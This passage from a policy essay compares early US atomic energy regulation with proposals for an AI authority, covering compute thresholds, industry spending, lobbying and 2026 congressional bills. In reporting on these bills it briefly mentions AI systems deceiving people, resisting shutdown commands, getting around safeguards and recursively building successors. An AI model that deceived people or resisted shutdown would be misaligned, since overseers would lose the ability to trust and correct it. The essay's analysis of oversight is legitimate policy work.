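| 1974 | 28 | 9 | Electricity use stops growing |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | NRC opens; Browns Ferry fire |
| 1976–77 | 7 | 11 | Electricity use grows again |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | Last orders for three decades |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | Three Mile Island |
| 1980–82 | 0 | 42 | Interest rates peak |

Reactor orders peaked in the two years after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, while the AEC was publicly arguing about emergency cooling, so stricter regulation did not deter utilities at first. Orders collapsed between 1974 and 1975, four years before Three Mile Island.

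Utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders before the NRC opened in January 1975, while the AEC was still in charge. Slowing demand gave them good reason to. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, and planners expected this to continue, but it did not grow at all in 1974 and averaged about 3% a year for the rest of the decade. Over ten years, growth of 7% a year nearly doubles demand, while growth of 3% adds about a third. A utility that had planned for 7% therefore needed only about a third of the extra capacity it had planned, and utilities cancelled coal plants as well as reactors.

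The NRC issued more than 40 construction permits in its first four years, many for reactors that utilities later abandoned. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Critics of the NRC often point out that no commercial reactor went from application to operation under the agency until 2023, but these cancellations explain that, and hardly anyone was applying for most of that time.

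Expected costs also influenced orders, so regulation may have contributed to the collapse indirectly. A utility that needed less electricity would cancel the plants whose costs it could not predict. But given the table, it is difficult to treat regulation as the main reason orders stopped when they did.

The NRC did sometimes obstruct nuclear power. It issued no full-power operating licences for more than a year after Three Mile Island. In 1984 one of its licensing boards refused to let the finished Byron plant in Illinois operate because it doubted the quality of construction, though the owner won a licence on appeal and the plant opened the next year. At Shoreham on Long Island, the NRC's new emergency-planning requirements let local officials resist a finished plant by refusing to take part in an evacuation plan. The NRC still licensed Shoreham at full power in 1989, but by then the owner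 had agreed with New York State to close it, and it never ran commercially.

Regulation may be a bigger obstacle for new designs. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing its first design for NRC approval and received final certification in January 2023, six years after it applied. A start-up with less money might never get a design certified. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from another small company, Oklo, because it didn't contain enough information. The delay argument is probably strongest here, since nobody can count the companies that looked at the process and decided not to apply. But NuScale's first customers cancelled their project ten months after the certification because the expected price had risen and too few utilities had signed up to buy the power.

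### Vogtle

Interest in large reactors returned in the 2000s, and utilities could use the combined licence that the NRC had created in 1989. Between 2012 and 2018 the agency licensed 14 new large reactors at eight sites. Companies began building four of them and finished two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Cheap natural gas and flat demand for electricity had made the others unattractive. All 14 had permission to build, so the NRC cannot have stopped the others at that point, although some may have missed their best chance during the earlier years of review.

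The Vogtle reactors, which began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, took more than twice as long to build as planned and cost more than double the estimate of about $14 billion. A November 2026 report from Columbia University examines testimony by William Jacobs, the independent construction monitor. One of the three main sources of delay he identified was the lack of a realistic schedule, according to the summary in nuclear-news' *Insights into Construction Delays at the Vogtle Nuclear Plant* (2026). Fortune (2023) reports that the plan to build large modules elsewhere and assemble them cheaply on the site did not work out, and that the delays drove the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, into bankruptcy. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and its sister project in South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines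 assumed.

The NRC contributed as well. In 2009 it required new reactors to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, then rejected Westinghouse's first attempt to redesign the outer building. Forsyth and colleagues mention an $800 million dispute between Vogtle's owners and contractors over delays in getting regulatory approvals. That is less than 6% of the eventual overrun, though the knock-on effects could have cost more. In 2012 inspectors found that some of the steel bars in the foundation did not match the approved design, so the owner had to request a licence amendment before it could pour the concrete. The combined licence settled safety questions before construction, as the Kemeny commission had wanted, but it also made small departures from the plan harder to correct.

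Chinese companies built four reactors of the same design as Vogtle's under a different regulator. They started in 2009, and the first, at Sanmen, began commercial operation in 2018, about four years late. This suggests that much of Vogtle's trouble came from starting construction before engineers had finished the new design.

Komanoff now supports nuclear power and blames Vogtle's high cost on its owner, Georgia Power. In *Beyond Vogtle* (2026), he and James Boucher call the company a "serial incompetent manager" that had also bungled the first two reactors at the site in the 1980s. They forecast that new American reactors will have overnight costs averaging $8,200 per kilowatt or less, about half of Vogtle's. The forecast relies on the costs of plants from the 1980s, and few of the people who built those plants are still working. Even so, if Komanoff and Boucher are right about Georgia Power,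 Vogtle is a poor measure of what regulation costs.

### Early authority or later rules

The available evidence suggests that regulation was an important cause of rising costs, but that other causes probably account for most of the increase. Eash-Gates and colleagues and Forsyth and colleagues attributed between a fifth and a third of the costs they studied directly to regulation. Neither group measured all the costs, and the true share would be higher if regulators were responsible for much of the extra steel and concrete. Some of the money also bought protection that people wanted, such as separating cables so that one fire could not destroy them all.

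Little of this cost came from the 1946 Act. The government monopoly on reactors ended more than a decade before costs began to climb, and most of the rules that companies complain about date from the 1970s or later. Congress and the courts would probably have demanded stricter rules once utilities were building dozens of large reactors near cities, no matter who had owned the first ones.

The AEC's early decisions made the later rules more expensive. In the 1960s it approved unfinished designs for ever larger reactors, and many of the safety questions it put off came up again in the 1970s, after construction had begun. If the AEC had been more patient, the industry would have grown more slowly at first but would have had less to rebuild.

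## Which conditions of 1946 does AI share?

The AEC began with unusual freedom because it owned the fuel and the plants, nobody bought atomic electricity, and no company had borrowed money to build a reactor. An American AI authority would start with much less freedom, though it would share some of the AEC's advantages and have a few of its own.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists many of the differences between nuclear technology in the 1940s and AI. It covers the failed attempt to put atomic weapons under international control, so some of its points matter less for a domestic agency. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that these years are a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

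| Condition | Atomic energy in 1946 | AI in late 2026 | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | A US Army programme | Private companies | No |
| Who owns the essential input | The government | Mostly private companies | No |
| How scarce and visible the input is | A few materials, made in huge plants | Chips from a few makers, many of them in huge data centres | Partly |
| How far knowledge has spread | Basic science public, production methods secret | Much research public, many models free to download | Mostly not |
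| Who depends on it | Almost nobody | More than a billion users | No |
| Foreign rivals | The Soviet Union, three years from its first bomb | China, which already builds advanced models | Partly |
| Whether a disaster has shown the danger | Two cities destroyed | Nothing comparable | No |

### Makers, knowledge and rivals

Private companies built modern AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep advancing it whatever governments do. These companies know the most about the technology, so an AI authority would have to ask them about it. The AEC was in the opposite position. Companies that wanted to understand reactors had to ask the agency, because it had inherited the Manhattan Project's records and many of its experts.

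Much of the knowledge about AI is public. In 2024 Klyman and Piliero noted that anyone could download many models just one generation behind the best. But the leading developers have become secretive about their newest work. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models, going back to 2022, predicted text they had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. Outsiders learned of this only because OpenAI chose to publish the data. The 1946 Act, by contrast, required the AEC to keep the Joint Committee fully informed.

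Foreign competition also matters more for AI now than it did for atomic energy in 1946. The United States then had the only atomic bombs, and no foreign company was selling reactors, so Congress could keep private owners out without losing a market to foreign competitors. By 1954 the Soviet Union had the bomb and Britain was building a power station, and fear of falling behind had become a reason to let companies in. An AI authority would face the same argument from its first day.

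Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons bring little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate against an attack. They see no such plateau for AI, which gives rivals less reason to stop. But they thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other, and had less directly opposed interests, than Washington and Moscow did in 1946.

### Compute as the nearest match

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run their models, is the nearest thing AI has to fissionable material. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that the match is close enough, but they describe a very narrow supply chain. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia, an American company, dominates chip design.

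Many of the chips go into buildings that are hard to hide. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to *AI scaling*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Outsiders could hardly make such estimates if large data centres were easy to hide. The gap is also some evidence that American export controls on advanced chips have slowed China down, though it comes from only one Chinese site.

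Developers badly want more compute, so an authority that could grant or withhold chips would have a good deal of leverage over them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for running AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

But the government would first have to take that power from whoever holds it now. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three leading American developers, together probably had less than a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts their share at under 4 million H100-equivalents out of about 16 million (an H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). Developers rent much of the compute they use. Anthropic has promised at least $269 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for compute, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026).

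These cloud companies are in something like the AEC's old position, because they own the computers the developer needs. They could attach safety conditions when they rent them out, much as Estep thought the government could when it supplied uranium. But they have little reason to be strict, because they also resell Anthropic's models. The arrangement might still help a regulator, which could supervise a few large cloud companies instead of every company that rents from them.

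The AEC also had a simpler input to control. Hardly anyone outside the government wanted enriched uranium in 1946, whereas most AI chips belong to organisations that are not training the most advanced models. An agency that rationed all AI chips would burden many companies to restrain a few. It would also struggle to count the chips, while the AEC only had to count what its own plants produced. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped AI chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, about an eighth of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total nine months earlier.

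Horowitz and Kahn think export controls can at best buy time because of smuggling and Chinese-made substitutes. That is weaker evidence about what a government could do at home. An American company trying to hide a large training run from an American regulator would have to conceal the building, the electricity supply and the staff from people who could get a search warrant.

Compute controls work best before a model exists. If a developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, other people can run copies on far less hardware than it took to train. Horowitz and Kahn point out that if free models are good enough for most purposes, governments and companies will have less need for restricted chips. Running thousands of copies at once still takes a large data centre, so a regulator could keep some control over anyone who wanted a huge team of AI agents, but almost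 none over a person who needed only one.

### A legal threshold at 10^26 operations

Better algorithms may weaken the comparison more than smuggling or open-weight models do. Governments have often used the number of operations in training to estimate roughly how capable a model will be. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic described the same number as a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a California law on advanced AI.

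According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below this line of 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. A law that applied only to models above the line would therefore leave out most of a leading developer's releases that year.

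According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic says it trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that much of the recent improvement had come from algorithms, and that relying on the 10^26 threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

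The disclosure covers most but not all of Anthropic's models. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the old threshold would still cover the models that probably matter most, at least for now.

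It might not do so for long. Nesov also guesses that new training methods in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective. If so, a developer could use 10^26 operations to match a model that had taken 3 × 10^26. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 10^25 in two years (3 × 3 = 9), and Anthropic's lower threshold would miss about as many models as the old one does now.

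Lowering the threshold also makes it harder to enforce. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. Training a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days would then take about 32,000 of these chips, or 0.2% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Training one with 10^25 operations in the same time would take about 3,200. The world's chips could support around 500 of the larger training runs at once, or 5,000 of the smaller ones. The real numbers would be far lower because most chips are doing other work, but a lower threshold would still give inspectors many more sites to consider.

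Nothing like this happened with fissionable material. Engineers learned to make bombs with less plutonium than they had used at Nagasaki, but they did not cut the amount tenfold in two years, and a chain reaction cannot run without nuclear fuel. On the forum, backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. That seems right, but nobody knows how much they require, and the amount is falling.

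The 1946 Act suggests a partial remedy. Congress let the AEC add to the Act's list of fissionable materials. An AI law could likewise use compute as a first filter and let the agency add models because of what they can do. McCandlish similarly argues that regulators should consider a model's abilities and how quickly AI is speeding up research, as well as compute. Compute still has one advantage over tests of ability because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

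### The weight of the industry

The clearest difference from 1946 is economic, because AI is already widely used. Klyman and Piliero note that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, gained 100 million users within months of its release in late 2022. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had reached 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026. The AEC could bar a use of atomic energy without anyone noticing the loss, but if an AI authority ordered a widely used model off the market, a large share of its users would notice within hours.

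Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion that quarter (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026 and spent more than $210 billion of that in the third quarter. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, very roughly $35 billion in today's money, so these four companies invested about six times as much in three months, though not all of it went to AI.

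A government that wanted to own AI as it once owned atomic energy would have to pay for it. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and several news outlets reported that Anthropic hoped to go public at a valuation of $1.5–2 trillion. Buying both companies at those prices would cost around $3 trillion, not including the data centres they rent.

The companies are large but not financially secure. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in one quarter and has committed $895.4 billion to compute and infrastructure, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* reports that OpenAI's annualized sales stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, and that its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections.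 Companies in this position cannot easily absorb a long delay, which would give a regulator's refusal more force but also make it harder for the regulator to refuse.

In 1956 the AEC worried that waiting might delay an important programme. An AI regulator would also have to worry about share prices. At the end of October the stock market lost about $1 trillion, partly because investors feared that technology companies were spending too much on AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). If a regulator blocked a major model in such a market, politicians might well blame the regulator for later losses.

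The industry has also entered elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. These political committees, which can spend unlimited sums, aimed to block state rules on AI and punish the legislators who promoted them. The main network is Leading the Future. Another network, Public First, takes the opposing side.

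The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost, but said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

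The money achieved less in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs changed tactics because of a bipartisan backlash. They put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Most of the Republicans they supported lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". These results are encouraging for people who want an AI authority, but the companies have hardly begun to spend. The whole $50.7 million is about 0.3% of what Anthropic took in during one quarter.

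Manufacturers and patent lawyers also lobbied Congress in 1946, but they were defending profits that atomic energy might bring one day. Investors have already put money into AI companies expecting the profits that those companies are now defending.

### Fear without a disaster

Members of Congress in 1946 had seen photographs of Hiroshima. AI has not yet caused mass deaths, and Zaidi and Dafoe think its dangers are harder to grasp because they can seem subtle, theoretical or fantastic. They also expect AI accidents to be harder to manage than accidents with nuclear bombs or power stations, because AI systems can learn and adapt. Supporters of an AI authority therefore have to argue for strict rules with less evidence of harm, even though the danger may be greater.

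*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties. They support doing something, but they do not necessarily want a licensing agency. In 1946 nearly everyone wanted federal control of the atom, and Congress still argued for ten months about what form it should take.

Some AI developers are themselves asking for limits, which hardly happened with atomic energy. Reactor companies in the 1950s wanted data, insurance and a guarantee that they could run what they built. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits and stay within each one until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the urgency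 of shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors OpenAI's data.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in OpenAI's. The proposed limit would depend on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it would not count what the model learns later, when developers train it to solve problems and write code.

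Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit on pre-training perplexity would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development. One worry is that companies could cheat, for example by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z and so scored badly at predicting ordinary text.

The proposals are voluntary, so a company that promises to hold back has to trust its rivals to do the same, which is a reason for a public authority to set the limit. The proposals also deserve a little suspicion, because the largest developers can afford rules that would keep out smaller ones, and some of OpenAI's investors are paying to defeat legislators who write such rules. Even so, unlike the AEC, an AI authority would start with a group of leading companies that have said publicly that they should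 not go as fast as they can.

*Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also told investors that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Companies list almost every imaginable risk when they sell shares, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. But reactor builders said much the same in 1957, and Congress responded by taking on most of the liability. If AI companies ever ask for similar help, the government could demand something in return, as Senator Anderson did when he added a requirement for public hearings to the reactor insurance bill.

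### What is still early

AI as a whole already has an industry, so no government can now decide what people may do with it before they start doing it. The period before that industry existed probably ended between late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 2025, when companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

It may still be early for some uses of AI. The most important is AI research itself, where an AI could eventually design and build its own successor without human help. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that this recursive self-improvement did not exist yet but could arrive sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

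AI that could develop its own successor resembles atomic power in 1946 in some ways. Only a few organisations could build it soon, they would need enormous data centres, and no customer depends on it. Requiring permission before AI is allowed to develop its successor would not shut down existing chatbots. Companies would lose something they hope to have, which is easier to forbid than something they already sell.

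But a weaker version is already part of their work. Anthropic said in the same article that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that the abilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

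This leaves an authority much less time than Congress had. If progress has doubled in speed, developers would advance as far during the 1946 Act's 90-day wait as they used to in six months. If an agency took 18 months to write its rules, the deadline President Trump gave the NRC in 2025, developers would meanwhile make what used to be three years of progress. Congress could deal with this by banning the activity first and studying it afterwards, as it did in 1946, but it would have to define clearly what the ban covers.

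The boundary is hard to draw because AI can take over research one task at a time, using tools that ordinary software companies also buy, whereas a reactor either sustains a chain reaction or does not. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when the company sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's public report that the company had already met it. Outsiders cannot settle the question because METR's full report contains material that the public cannot see. A government agency could demand that evidence, but at present the company decides when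 it has met its own threshold.

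## What would current AI proposals reproduce?

Most of the American proposals of 2026 that draw on the atomic agencies copy only one part. Some would give Congress a committee devoted to AI, others would create a commission or a cabinet department, and one borrows little more than the name. None would have the government own the chips or the models, so a new body's leverage would come only from the law.

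The Congress that received these bills ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But President Trump, who has resisted more oversight of AI companies, can veto new bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

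| Proposal | What it takes from the atomic agencies | Could the new body stop a model? | Would it also promote AI? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint committee on AI | The Joint Committee of 1946 | No, but it could draft a law that did | Not by design | Proposed |
| AI Regulatory Commission | The NRC's five-member structure | In an emergency | Not by design | Outlined in an essay |
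| Department of Artificial Intelligence | The AEC's control before use | Yes | Not by design | Bill unveiled in September |
| ATOMIC Act testing programme | The name and the national laboratories | Apparently not | Yes, the Energy Department already does | House bill introduced in July |

### A joint committee on AI

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, makes the most direct appeal to 1946. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reports that she wants an immediate pause on the most advanced models, on new data centres and on sales of powerful chips to China. She also proposes a committee of both chambers modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Slotkin (2026) wrote on 7 December that it should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight".

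No committee can pass a law, but the old Joint Committee was unusual because every atomic energy bill went to it and it could send its own bills to both chambers. Many select committees can only hold hearings and write reports, so much depends on which kind Congress creates. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) shows that Senate Democrats were still debating in November how to set rules quickly. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants a joint select committee mainly to deal with AI systems that do AI research, which it considers an urgent threat.

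A joint committee has a practical advantage over the other proposals because the two chambers can create one by concurrent resolution, which Trump could not veto. A minority in the Senate could still try to block the resolution, and any law the committee drafted would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. But the committee could start hiring experts and summoning witnesses immediately, whereas members of Congress who follow AI only occasionally have to rely heavily on what the companies tell them.

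The new committee could become an advocate for AI, even though its leading sponsor wants a pause. The old committee became an advocate for reactors after it had begun by guarding a dangerous secret. AI companies can also fund election campaigns, which hardly any atomic company was doing in 1946. Newsweek reports that Representative Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, told his followers he didn't think Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it". Three House members are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group with no legal powers, whose name already combines the two aims.

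Congress could reduce the danger by giving the committee an end date and letting other committees keep some authority over AI. Both changes would sacrifice some of the speed and expertise that are the reason for having the committee.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) instead suggests a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts, like the ones Congress set up after the Cold War and the attacks of September 11. A commission that disbands after reporting has little time to grow attached to an industry. But it can't check what anyone does with its advice, and some of its private members would probably come from the AI companies.

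### A commission like the NRC

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants an independent agency like the NRC. An agency modeled closely on the NRC would license, inspect and fine developers, and would have no duty to promote AI.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, sets out a more detailed design in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). He proposes a five-member commission that could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose fines, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He sets no threshold for which companies the commission would cover, and he describes his notes as preliminary and tentative.

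Sunstein is unsure whether the commission should license AI. This matters more than most of the other details, because much of the NRC's leverage comes from the need for its permission to build or run a reactor. A commission that could only write rules and impose fines could fine a company only after catching it breaking a rule. The emergency power would help, but only with dangers that the commission had already noticed.

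He is also unsure whether AI companies should pay for the commission. The NRC charges its licensees for most of its budget, but Congress still decides how much it may spend, so a senator could threaten it with deep cuts in 1998. Fees would therefore not free the AI commission from politicians. They might also give its staff a reason to worry about the finances of the few companies that paid most of the fees.

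The harder problem is independence. Sunstein thinks the Supreme Court's ruling for Trump in June probably means that Congress can no longer constitutionally protect the commissioners from dismissal. He suggests the president could instead publicly agree to dismiss them only for cause. He admits nobody could enforce the agreement but thinks it could still be important.

Such a promise is hard to rely on. Christopher Hanson lost his seat at the NRC even though a statute still protected him on paper, and the next president would not have made the promise. Still, a five-member commission has some value without legal protection, because its members can disagree in public. Thomas Murray, a commissioner, told Congress about the safety advisers' doubts about the Fermi reactor and then voted against the permit. A commissioner who did the same today would run a greater risk of being removed.

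### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, comes closest to the 1946 Act because it would start with a ban and grant permission later. It would prohibit any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

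A new cabinet department would enforce the ban, monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycles, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting a shutdown command. A board of experts would advise it, much as nine civilians advised the AEC. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which the sponsors' summary does not define.

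The superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would stop work on advanced AI at once. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter. Developers would have to submit plans before they began and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

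This resembles the AEC's construction permit and operating licence, and it could have the same weakness, since the final decision would come after the developer had spent most of the money. A company can also use a trained model in its own laboratories while it waits for permission to sell it, which was not possible with a reactor that had no fuel. The department would need to use its monitoring powers during this period, or be very strict about the first approval, when nobody could yet test the model.

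The pause also gives the president a great deal of control. The 1946 waiting period ended automatically after 90 days in session, but this pause would end only when the executive branch had built a department. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who wanted faster progress could fill them with people who would write permissive rules.

The sponsors list no duty to promote AI, so on paper the department would regulate AI without also promoting it, whereas the AEC did both for atomic energy. But the president could fire the department's head, like any cabinet secretary. The week Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reports. Under a president with that view, the department might come under pressure to promote AI, whatever its statute required.

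Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has support from some current employees of AI companies but faces long odds. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. One reason for caution is that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans. Today's chatbots sometimes deceive people, so a strict reading could outlaw products already in use, while a loose one might leave the ban with little effect.

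### The ATOMIC Act

The initials of the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026) spell ATOMIC. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced it on 27 July with Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and it is still in committee.

The ATOMIC Act would have the Energy Department use its national laboratories to test the most advanced AI systems for nuclear-related risks. These risks include giving out sensitive nuclear information, getting around safeguards and behaving deceptively (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). Developers would have to give the testers secure access and technical information. The programme would run for seven years, with a first report to Congress within a year.

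Jacobs' office says the bill applies to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that a company could also qualify based on how much compute it used, and that the bill defines advanced AI by a threshold of 10^26. Few companies would qualify either way.

KSL also lists what would count as an "AI nuclear incident", including an AI system generating restricted data, the secret category that Congress created in 1946. But an aide to Maloy described the programme as research and told KSL, "That's not putting guardrails on it." The aide expected lawmakers to discuss guardrails later. A developer whose model did badly in the tests could apparently still release it.

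So the ATOMIC Act has much less in common with the 1946 Act than its name suggests. The closest it comes to a shared feature is a report advising Congress on whether new laws are needed, but that report would not delay any release.

The Energy Department would also be testing a technology that it promotes. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that a week before the bill, the White House announced a plan to invest $5 billion in the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in government science. The department is taking part and had just selected 278 projects involving 342 institutions. The AEC had a similar conflict when its reactor developers controlled the money for safety experiments.

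The conflict would probably do less harm here, because the Energy Department would not be licensing anyone and people who guard weapon secrets have good reason to take leaks seriously. The likelier risk is that the testers would check carefully for leaks of nuclear secrets but less carefully for faults in the systems their own department was buying.

A Senate bill from 2025, S. 2938, would give the same department much more power. Developers could not deploy a covered model, or release it for anyone to download, without complying with the Energy Department's evaluation programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes as enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems doubtful at the minimum rate, which is roughly half of 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about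 $185 million a day.

### A 90-day wait for AI models

None of these proposals revives the 1946 rule under which the AEC had to report to Congress on a new use of atomic energy and then wait 90 days before licensing it. Sunstein's commission might have to produce a report on dangers within 90 days of its creation, but no company would have to wait for it. The old rule would probably be legal today. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court stopped Congress from cancelling executive decisions without passing a law, but it did not object to rules that make an agency report and wait.

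If Congress had applied the rule to every new AI model, customers would not yet have had any of Google's last four models on the day the fourth came out. That model, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November 2026, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, counted it as Google's fourth in seven weeks. If an agency had sent Congress its report on each model the day it actually came out, Neon would have had to wait until 16 February 2027. The first of the four came out around 30 September at the earliest, so it would have had to wait until about 29 December.

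These dates assume that Congress stays in session. The 1946 rule did not count adjournments of more than three days, but both chambers now hold brief sessions every few days during most of their breaks, so the count would rarely pause.

Each model would reach customers three months late, but because the waits would overlap, Google could still release models as often as before. The queue is the bigger problem. The number of models waiting equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long each one waits. Four models in 49 days is about one every 12 days, so a 90-day wait would put about seven in the queue (4/49 × 90). If the agency also needed 30 days to write each report, the total wait would be 120 days and about ten Google models would be in the queue at once. The agency would be writing about 30 reports a year on Google alone.

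The first report could be very useful. Government testers could look for dangerous abilities and check Google's own results. They could also study the wider effects on society, which the 1946 Act required and a company has little reason to do. The fourth report would mostly repeat the third, and overworked staff would be tempted to copy it. Congress could not learn much from any of the reports about how millions of people would use the model, unless the agency allowed a limited release during the wait.

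The delay would sometimes make people less safe. If a new version fixed a fault in an old one, customers would have to keep using the faulty version for three more months.

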